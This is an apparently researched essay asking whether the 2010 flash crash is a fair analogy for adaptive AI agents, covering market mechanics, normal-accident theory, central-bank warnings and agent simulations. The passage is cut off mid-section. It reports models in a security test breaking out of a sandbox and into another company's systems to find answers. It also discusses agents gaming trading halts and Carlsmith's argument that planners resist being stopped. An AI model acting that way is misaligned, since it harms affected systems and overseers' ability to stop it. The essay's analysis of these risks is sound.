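# Are fixed trading algorithms a weak analogy for adaptive AI agents acting at speed?

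## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and what it is compared with

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes. The best-known one happened in US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, lost roughly 1,000 points in about four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them over the next fifteen. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Much of the trading came from computer programs reacting to one another's orders.

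Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the flash crash as a preview of what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, could do faster than people can react. Whether it is a good preview depends on what the trading programs did that day, which short retellings tend to leave out.

### The market and its programs

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and in May 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000. Buyers and sellers post orders at stated prices in an order book, where they rest until someone accepts them. Traders call the market liquid when the book holds enough orders for a large trade to go through without moving the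 price much.

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by a preset rule, to avoid overwhelming the order book. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs make very many trades at very short intervals and hold positions only briefly. They act as intermediaries, buying from sellers who arrive now and selling to buyers who arrive a moment later, and they keep their own holdings small.

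### From 2:32 to 2:51 in the afternoon

In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stock markets. Their staffs' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), remains the standard chronology of the crash. All times below are Eastern.

Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 resting orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, unnamed in the report but identified in later studies as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The firm had made a sale of that size before, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took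 more than five hours to sell. This time it chose an execution algorithm with a target of selling 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, arbitrageurs and some longer-term investors bought the first batches. The arbitrageurs sold the matching shares as they bought the falling futures, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, near the top of their usual range, and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. The selling program sent its orders faster because volume was rising.

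Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. They were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the report calls a "hot potato" effect. Resting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's "stop logic", a form of circuit breaker, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A circuit breaker is an automatic pause in trading set off by a price move of a stated size. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) explain how stop logic works in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. Many traders leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a given level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, creating a cascade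 that enlarges the first fall. The stop logic pauses trading when such orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The response delay, the time from the start of a harmful process until someone or something stops it, was thirteen and a half minutes from the start of the sale, or about four and a half from the steep part of the fall. Another program with a fixed rule stopped the fall, and the separate, market-wide circuit breakers never fired.

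The selling program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so after it, finishing by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. Its rule was based on trading volume, which was high in both the crash and the rally, so it did not distinguish between them.

The disruption was worse in individual shares, and there people did intervene. Many trading firms' systems had paused themselves after prices moved past preset limits, and staff had to determine whether the data were wrong or there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew, leaving so few buyers that some sell orders met only placeholder bids of a penny. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes an account in which Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled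 more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. The exchange's single pause in the E-mini had given buyers time to return, but dozens of uncoordinated pauses by private firms helped cause the shortage of buyers for shares.

The cause of the recovery is less settled than most retellings suggest. The CFTC and SEC treat the five-second pause as effective. Aldrich and colleagues, who examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, found another possible cause at almost the same moment. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later, and once the lag hit 90 seconds, they began to be labelled "delayed". Prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the pause caused the recovery, was necessary but not sufficient, or mattered less than the labels. Their finding is preliminary, and the official report had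 already judged that data delays were not the primary factor, but it is a reason to be cautious about crediting the pause with the recovery.

### Why a volume rule speeds up

The program sells more when trading is heavy and less when it is light. This seems prudent, since a busy market can presumably absorb more, but the volume includes the program's own sales and every resale by an intermediary who did not want to keep the contract.

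The program's actual rule was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900 in its first minute. If long-term investors buy all 900 and keep them, total volume is 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. If intermediaries instead buy each contract and pass it on five more times within the minute, the 900 sales generate 5,400 contracts of volume, the total is 15,400, and the program sells 1,386 in the next minute.

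| Contracts the program sells | Nobody passes them on | Passed on 5 times each | Passed on 12 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| Minute 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | no limit |

If intermediaries pass each contract on *k* times, the next minute's sales are 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + *k*) × this minute's sales). The rate settles if 0.09 × (1 + *k*) is below 1, which means *k* must be below about 10. Above that, the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. Demand from outside investors does not increase at any point in the example.

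Volume was misleading during the hot-potato seconds. With 27,000 contracts traded, the 9% rule would allow about 2,400 more to be sold, even though high-frequency traders had taken on only about 200. Kyle, one of Kirilenko's co-authors, also argues in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

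How much of the crash this feedback explains is disputed. CME Group, the exchange's owner, objected at the time that the program had made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of its order went through while the market was rising. Both figures are compatible with the official account. A rule based on the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume surges (if volume doubles, 9% of the old figure is 4.5% of the new one). A share of total volume also means little when intermediaries produce so much of that volume by trading with each other, so net figures are more useful. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the CFTC and SEC, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 would cover that whole gap, though others might have traded differently in its absence. CME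 Group's objection does show that the program did not cause the last plunge alone, and that its acceleration cannot have been the main force in those final minutes.

Later studies mostly accept that the sale played a part, but disagree about what made the market so fragile. Aldrich and colleagues find the official explanation consistent with their data and think it highly unlikely that fake sell orders from a London trader, Navinder Sarao, caused the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasize a breakdown in arbitrage between markets, which left the seller dependent on the buyers in the one venue it was using.

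### What the high-frequency traders did differently

High-frequency traders changed their behaviour very little during the flash crash, as far as anyone can measure. Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data, covering every regular-hours trade in the June E-mini from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side, for more than 15,000 accounts. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold steadily and held little relative to what it traded (among other tests, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume). They called the sixteen busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. They assigned these labels using only the first three days, so an account that behaved quite differently on 6 May, the day of the crash, would keep its label and the difference would show up in the results.

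The intermediaries' combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so their normal holdings were too small to absorb a sell order of 75,000. To see whether their behaviour changed, the researchers estimated how each group's holdings changed from second to second with the current price change and those of the previous twenty seconds. Then they tested whether this relation was different while prices were falling on 6 May. It was different for the Market Makers. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the price terms shifted significantly, and a joint test found no reliable sign of change. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 version of the paper that if the dates and prices were removed from the four daily charts of high-frequency holdings, a reader could not pick out the day of the crash.

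High-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash, but that behaviour was not harmless. On ordinary days, too, they bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, often just ahead of everyone else. From 3 to 5 May they made about 34% of the purchases that filled resting sell orders, but nearly 58% of the last hundred contracts bought before the price ticked up. The paper interprets this as latency arbitrage, which means profiting by acting on public information faster than others. In a calm market, this makes small price moves happen a few milliseconds sooner. The 2014 version argues that in a market that is already falling, the same behaviour deepens the fall, and it concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

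"Did not change" means only that the test detected no difference, which does not prove there was none. The researchers could also see only completed trades, not the firms' code or the orders they withdrew. Some other measures did change, including the High Frequency Traders' share of the last hundred contracts sold before a downward tick, which dropped from 55% on the earlier days to 39% on 6 May. A fixed strategy, a rule from market conditions to orders that does not change while the program runs, could produce a drop like that simply because conditions had changed. The data are therefore consistent with fixed strategies operating in an abnormal market, and can be explained without assuming that any program learned that afternoon.

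### Three contrasts that are often run together

People who say that AI agents are different in kind from trading programs usually have several differences in mind at once. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), for instance, starts from systems with a growing ability to adapt, plan and act over long periods to achieve goals. These abilities often occur together, but a system can have one without the others, so showing that it has one may not support an argument that depends on another.

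One contrast is between fixed programs and adaptive agents. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to what happened when it acted. A fixed program can also respond to conditions, as a thermostat does when it turns a boiler on and off, so the two are easy to confuse. CME Group's statement describes the 2010 orders as designed to "dynamically adapt to market liquidity", and their pace did vary. But the program was fixed by the definition used here, because the rule that set the pace was the same at 2:32 and at 2:51, although the program's own selling had by then helped to wreck the market.

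Another distinction is between reacting and planning. A reactive system acts directly on its present input, whereas a planner compares possible actions by their expected results. The selling program reacted to the previous minute of trading and did not plan ahead. Planning is also different from adaptation. A chess engine searches many moves ahead, yet it may play its thousandth game by exactly the same rules as its first.

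Finally, a goal-directed agent selects actions by how much it expects them to contribute to an outcome, and selects others when the first are blocked. Waddell & Reed's goal was to protect its portfolio, but its program had only a quota and a pace. When the exchange halted trading for five seconds, the reported rule contained no alternative, such as selling a related fund on another exchange, and no way to detect that selling at the bottom was a poor way to protect the portfolio. The program was therefore fixed, reactive and goal-free, which puts it at the simple end of all three scales.

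A present-day language-model agent falls at a different point on each of these scales, though not always at the far end. It consists of a language model inside software that gives the model instructions, tools and often a memory. The agent adapts in the short run, using the result of each step in a task to change the next. The underlying model usually stays the same during use, and the agent loses what it has learned after the task unless the software stores it. Agents differ clearly from the algorithms of 2010 in how they plan. Chan and colleagues describe an early example, AutoGPT, in which the model receives a broad goal, then repeatedly writes out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

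It is harder to judge whether current agents are goal-directed. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that many of them do not simply maximise one score, because training, instructions, permissions and monitoring all shape what they do. But they can look for another route when the first is blocked. He cites a case that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which models taking a computer-security test without open internet access found an unknown flaw in a piece of intermediary software, used it to get online and broke into part of another company's systems to look for the answers. The models were running with some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Their behaviour still meets the definition of goal-direction, which the 2010 program does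 not come close to meeting.

### The comparison and the objection

In the 2010 flash crash, simple programs, none of them malfunctioning, drove a market down within minutes, before the people responsible for them understood what was happening. AI agents that respond to one another could do the same. Chan and colleagues warn of feedback loops like those of 2010 and of agents that take several consequential actions before a human notices. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) extends the concern from finance to all the world's networked systems.

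The objection to the analogy is that the programs of 2010 could neither foresee a pause nor look for a way around it, whereas a capable agent might do both. The 2010 crash ended after a five-second halt, but that may be a poor guide to what would stop a crash involving such agents. Brunnermeier counts flash crashes as a warning, but denies that delegating to an AI agent is just more sophisticated algorithmic trading. He argues that AI traders whose decision rules people cannot read could game a halt rule as they might any other specification.

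## The view that speed and interaction are enough

Brunnermeier's worry about a gamed halt assumes an agent with some reason to keep trading. People who defend the comparison with 2010 can agree that such an agent would be dangerous and still think the objection misses their point, because the 2010 crash did not require programs to have goals. On their view, a disaster needs only fast parts that are tightly linked and react similarly, and AI agents will meet all three conditions. The simplicity of the 2010 programs then supports the analogy, because if a quota and a few price rules could empty an order book, large numbers of AI agents are a reason to worry even without evidence that any of them would scheme.

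### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave this idea its classic form in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He wanted to explain accidents in which several small failures, each harmless alone, combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no operator can understand at the time. He traced these accidents to two properties of a system.

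Complex interaction means that parts affect one another along paths that nobody planned or can easily see, often because one part does several jobs or an output loops back as an input. Tight coupling means that the system has no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. The only buffers are those the designers thought to include.

Either property alone is manageable. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know how dams fail. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a problem in one department can usually wait a week. Perrow argued that occasional serious accidents are inherent in systems with both properties. He called these accidents "normal" for that reason, not because they are frequent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the theory to AI and stresses that such accidents can happen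 even when every component appears to work as intended.

US markets in 2010 had both properties. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, and its own sales added to that volume. Arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares, a path that a fund company hedging its portfolio had little reason to consider. The coupling was tight because arbitrage programs pull the prices of futures, funds and shares back into line within fractions of a second. The exchange's five-second pause added some slack to one of these links. Private trading firms had their own pauses, which together drove out the buyers. This fits another of Perrow's themes, that safety devices are also parts of the system and can interact like any others.

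Speed matters because a link is tight if trouble crosses it faster than someone can respond. An agent that makes the same decisions as a human trader, but sooner, therefore tightens every link it is part of.

Perrow's theory is much easier to apply after an accident than before one. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow had never defined complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to measure them, and that few real accidents fit the theory. Perrow himself declined to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident. He thought complexity explained it less well than the motives of bankers and politicians, who had seen the dangers and accepted them because they profited. The theory is a good guide to where unplanned disasters are possible, but it doesn't predict how often to expect them.

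### Price moves too fast for people

One crash is weak evidence for a general claim about fast machines. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for smaller ones in millisecond records of US share trading from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted an event if a share price ticked in one direction at least ten times in a row and moved by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, including both crashes and upward spikes, or about fourteen per trading day. The ten most affected companies were major international banks, and the events became more frequent around the onset of the 2008 crisis.

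Johnson and colleagues also found that the sizes of the longer events followed a power law, a pattern in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs roughly 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in check, so they interpreted the break as the point where people become too slow to take part and machines trade only with each other. They argue that a program acting this fast can process very little information and so has few strategies to choose from, which leads many programs to use the same strategy and trade the same way at once.

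If this is right, speed accelerates existing behaviour and also produces similar reactions by itself. Speed and similar reactions are two of the view's three ingredients, so speed alone would be enough to supply both.

Market rules offer another explanation for many of these events, though. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied the four most volatile months of roughly the same period and blamed those rules. US rules allow an "intermarket sweep order", which an exchange fills from its own order book without first checking for better prices elsewhere. One large order like this can run through a thin book in milliseconds and cause a string of downward ticks, so a single impatient seller could produce such an event without a crowd of algorithms.

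The trading records also didn't identify the traders. Johnson and colleagues inferred the all-machine phase from timing, and the match with a human reaction time is only suggestive, especially as the break comes at a different point for spikes than for crashes. The link with 2008 may reflect little more than thin order books and volatile prices during a crisis. The data are good evidence that large price moves routinely begin and end before a person could intervene, but much weaker evidence that interaction among programs causes them. Events this brief also do little lasting damage.

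### How writers on AI risk use the precedent

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement of the view in the AI literature in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report that includes the flash crash as a case study. They sort failures among AI agents by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They list seven risk factors behind these failures, including network effects and feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another. They describe these factors as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. They cite Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the crash to support the point that errors tolerable in isolation could compound in a network of agents.

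Hammond and colleagues also give a reason to expect the conditions of 2010 to spread. Agents that act alone and adapt while in use will have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person, so people will adopt them widely, which will bring the agents into contact with one another. This part of the argument seems sound and needs no assumption about the agents' goals. But Hammond and colleagues also expect advanced AI to bring phenomena that differ fundamentally from those of earlier technology.

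Chin uses the crash as a historical precedent for gradual loss of control. The crash itself was sudden, so the comparison makes more sense if the gradual part is the years before, when firms handed one small decision after another to programs and no single step looked like giving up control of the market. The crash then revealed how much they had handed over. But the loss of control wasn't permanent. People regained control of the market within the hour and cancelled the worst trades, whereas the fear about gradual loss of control is that nobody will be able to do that.

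The stakes of this argument are highest in war. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, warns of a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate a clash before commanders understand it. He borrows the mechanism from markets, but points out that a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, whereas no outside authority can pause a fight between two armies. Rivals also keep their programs secret, so neither side can test beforehand how its own will behave against the other's.

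In Scharre's other commercial example, nobody lost money. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that set the price of a textbook on flies from each other's prices. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first one's. Each round of repricing multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it passed $23 million before anyone intervened. The programs were as simple as any in the 2010 flash crash, but the price took weeks to climb. Interaction was enough to make the price absurd, but it would have done harm only if someone had been buying or if the loop had involved something more important than a textbook.

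Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make the same argument about automated retaliation. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles false and did not report it as an attack. If the response had been automated, he would have had no chance to act on his doubts.

No flash war has happened, so the argument rests on the analogy with markets, and one of Perrow's conditions, tight coupling, is less certain to hold between armies. Markets are tightly coupled because they share prices that anyone may trade on, whereas two armies become tightly coupled only if both governments let machines return fire without human approval. A government can refuse to allow that, though both Scharre and Hendrycks et al. worry about the competitive pressure to react first.

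### The Bank of England in 2026

Central banks have reached a similar view by different reasoning. They have long known that well-run firms can together form an unstable system, because every firm may sensibly do the same thing on the same day. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, applied this idea to AI in its *Financial Stability in Focus* paper of April 2025.

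Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, took this view further at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that AI agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Regulators therefore have to consider whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She did not expect a human to approve every action an agent takes.

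Breeden also raised the possibility of safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research rather than a plan, along with whether markets are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include the public interest. The research is Project Logos, in which the Bank, the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements place language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which features of their design produce herding.

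The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It connects these developments mainly with cyber and operational risk and with firms' reliance on the same technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Financial Policy Committee's concern that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators have less time to respond. This could happen even if each system does what its owner intended. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made the same point that month. In remarks covered by CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he warned that legitimate agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed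 up a bank run.

These warnings are mostly about the future, as the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited. Business Quarter reports that in a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full had agents supporting decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

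Using a variety of models may help less than one would hope. In the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an expert group that advises the Bank and the Authority noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures even where the underlying models differ.

### Four hundred agents in a falling market

The most direct test of the view so far is a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), in which 400 language-model agents deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved. What this result means depends on how the simulation produced it.

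The study first measured how three models trade: gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the stock, the price change over the past five minutes, whether a bad headline had appeared, and whether the 300 shares the model already owned were newly bought or showing a 3% loss. Without a headline, Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if its shares were already at a loss. When its shares were at a loss, DeepSeek tended to sell after large falls, and did so in 89% of answers when the price was down 6%.

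Wang and Saxena turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to simulated agents. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the delay they had measured in TradingAgents, a popular open-source design. The simulated asset was worth $100, and "value traders" bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below that. A program then sold 220,000 shares in five minutes.

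The depth of the fall follows almost directly from these numbers. The program sells about 733 shares a second, and the value traders buy at that rate once the price is about $9.20 too low. Every further 80 shares sold per second lowers the price by another dollar. If 400 agents sold all their shares evenly over one four-minute cycle, they would add 500 shares a second and lower the price by about another $6.25. In the simulation, the price falls further than this because their orders arrive unevenly and the market thins as volatility rises.

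The 17.3% fall was with DeepSeek agents. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with 400 Luna agents, which all reacted identically by doing nothing, it stayed at 9.2%. Similar reactions are therefore not enough to deepen a crash. They also have to push in the same direction as the original disturbance, and whether they do seems to depend on quirks of a model that its users may never have examined.

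Wang and Saxena reran the DeepSeek version under many other conditions, including these:

| Condition | Fall with no agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every 120 seconds | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent on its own cycle, 60 to 600 seconds | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
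| Five different investor personas | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Half as many value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |

The agents made the crash worse every time. Variety among them lessened this effect but did not eliminate it. In one case, however, giving Luna agents different personas made some of them momentum traders, who sold as prices fell, and the crash deepened to 12.7%.

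Speed has a large effect even though the agents are slow by trading standards. Even at one decision a minute, they are far slower than the high-frequency traders of 2010, and a person watching the screen could keep up with any one of them. They do damage because the market cannot absorb their combined sales before they decide again. This fits Perrow's idea of coupling better than it fits the popular idea of machines acting too fast for people to follow.

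"2010-sized" refers only to the percentage. The simulated program sells about $22 million of one stock, whereas the program in 2010 sold $4.1 billion of futures, and Wang and Saxena compare their market to a thinly traded share. It would take more agents to do the same in a deeper market. The DeepSeek probabilities are based on nine answers for each market state, although the result stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% when those answers were resampled. The researchers also checked their method by letting a live model make the decisions, but that check used Luna and a fake headline, so no live model has reproduced the 17.3%.

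The simulated agents are fixed strategies by the definitions used here. They follow a table of probabilities that never changes, and they neither learn during the crash nor plan for its end. The simulation is therefore a fair test of the claim that no plan is needed, and its results support that claim, at least for a small market and a model inclined to sell when prices fall. It does not show whether agents that learned or planned would do better or worse.

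Early evidence suggests that real agents will react alike, which supports the view that speed and interaction are enough. Wang and Saxena cite a simulated market in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. The more capable models behaved more alike.

### What the view concedes about goals

Few people who take this view think that goals are irrelevant. Breeden said that similar agents would be most dangerous if their objectives drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned of collusion among trading agents as well as volatility. Safeguards still have to work even when no agent has a bad goal, so proving that each agent is well behaved cannot be the whole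 defence.

The simulation supports this view. Wang and Saxena tested two rules that operate outside the language model and don't depend on its reasons. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, and the other stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Either rule alone brought the DeepSeek crash back to 9.2%. A stop-loss order, a standard safety device that sells at the same 3% threshold, made the crash worse, as Perrow would have expected. In 400 of 450 runs the price lost more than half its value, because each batch of forced sales pushed other agents over their own limits.

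The two successful rules faced agents that could not notice a limit, let alone trade ahead of it. Their success shows that any market with AI agents needs at least these rules, but it gives defenders of the analogy no grounds for claiming that the rules would be enough against agents that can do these things.

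## The view that planning and learning change the danger

An agent that can notice a trading limit can also allow for it before it trades, which is why some people think the comparison with the 2010 flash crash is weak. They can accept that fixed programs sometimes wreck markets by accident, and that tight coupling makes such accidents more likely. But they aren't reassured that prices recovered after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. They argue that an agent that expected the pause might have traded differently in the minutes before it.

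### The argument in premises

Most writers give this argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes:

1. The programs in the 2010 crash followed fixed strategies. Nothing in their rules depended on what anyone might do to stop them.
2. A planner with an objective chooses actions by their expected results. If it has a usable model of the people and systems that might stop it, those results include their response.
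3. Some AI agents will act in markets, or in other fast and tightly coupled systems, as planners of this kind.
4. For some objectives that people will really give these agents, the best available plan weakens a safeguard, for example by acting before it starts, moving to where it does not apply, or enlarging the disturbance it exists to contain.
5. A safeguard's past record is good evidence about its future only if the behaviour it faces stays much the same.
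6. Therefore, a record of stopping fixed programs is weak evidence that the same safeguards would stop such agents.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical. The evidence for premise 1 is good but indirect. Kirilenko and colleagues found no reliable sign that high-frequency traders changed their behaviour, and the selling program's reported rule did not mention a halt. Premise 2 is close to a definition. Premise 5 is an ordinary rule of inference. For example, if a latch has held a door against the wind for ten years, that doesn't show it will stop a person who can lift it. The main disagreement is over whether agents of this kind will trade, and whether weakening a safeguard will ever be their best plan.

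Pauses could still work, since an exchange that has stopped matching orders stops everyone's orders, including those of an agent that can plan. But the 2010 record contains no information about how such an agent would have traded just before the halt, or where else it would have traded during it. Even if this argument is right, the crash remains a warning about accidents.

Learning can lead to the same result without any foresight. If a firm trains a program by trial and error in a market with a trading pause, the program will end up with whatever behavior earned the most there, even if it has no concept of a pause. The difference between learning and planning matters when a safeguard is new or rarely used, because a learner has to encounter it many times, in real trading or in simulation, while a planner could allow for it after only reading the exchange's rule book.

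### What the selling program lacked

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers a more exact way to describe the gap between the 2010 program and a capable agent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers highly capable AI systems that also have agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means that a system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. A system with both can work out that being stopped would end its plan. Because staying in operation is useful for almost any objective, the system may resist being stopped even if nobody gave it a goal of survival.

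The selling program did not plan, and it met neither condition. Its only "model" of the world was the previous minute's trading volume, and it had no representation of the exchange, the stop logic or the fund company that owned it.

A system can also plan without being strategically aware. A chess engine models only the game, so it cannot take into account that someone might unplug it.

Carlsmith set his conditions for a much larger question, whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. Weaker conditions are enough for the case against the market analogy, because an agent could get around a trading halt with a decent model of the exchange, its supervisors and the other traders. It would not have to understand power in general.

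### Hazards and adversaries

Risk analysts met the same problem in counterterrorism. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method developed for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors, estimates how often something will go wrong, how likely it is to get past the defences and how much damage it will do. This works for hazards such as floods, which don't adapt to the defences. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that it does not generally work for intelligent adversaries, who research their options before they act. Even well-calibrated experts can get the probabilities wrong, because attackers will act on information the experts don't have. Brown and Cox recommend defences that work well across a range of probabilities over ones that are best for a single estimate.

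To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a building has two entrances and one guard, who stops anyone at his entrance. An intruder who gets in through the north entrance does 4 units of damage, and one who gets in through the south does 1. In the past, nine out of ten intruders tried the north entrance. The table gives the expected damage per attempt.

| Guard's routine | Intruders keep their past habits | Intruders study the routine first |
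|---|---|---|
| Always at the north entrance | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| At random, 80% of the time at the north | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Judged by the past record, the guard should always stand at the north entrance. Intruders who know this will use the south one, and the damage will be ten times the amount predicted from the record. The random routine looks wasteful on the same record, but the expected damage is the same whichever entrance the intruders choose, and no other split between the entrances keeps it lower against intruders who know the odds. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes research on "security games" of this type, in which the defender commits to a randomised schedule and the attacker picks the best response. Los Angeles International Airport used a system based on such a game.

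A trading agent falls somewhere between a hazard and an adversary. It isn't trying to defeat the exchange, but it may still react to the exchange's defences because they affect its profits. Similarly, a tax adviser doesn't want to harm the treasury, but once he has read a new tax law, last year's receipts are a poor guide to what the tax will raise. More generally, patterns in people's past behaviour may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust to the new policy. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

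Past records still have some value, because adapting also has drawbacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a study of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The researchers found that a spoofer could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but its spoofing became less effective as it did. A defence can therefore remain partly effective even against a trader that adapts to evade it.

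### Val and Flo

Both kinds of danger appear in a thought experiment from *Monsters in the deep*, a speech Jonathan Hall (2024) gave at the University of Exeter as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall, a former trader, thought neural networks could one day choose and carry out trading strategies for themselves, and he imagined two such networks.

"Val" trades on value. It learns from past prices and all readable financial data until it is in effect a simulation of the market, then buys cheap assets and sells expensive ones, within limits on risk and losses. If Val does this better than people, investors will move their money to it and human value traders will leave. Hall saw this happen in his own career. He once competed to be first to trade on US employment figures, and he thinks no sensible person would now try to do that by hand.

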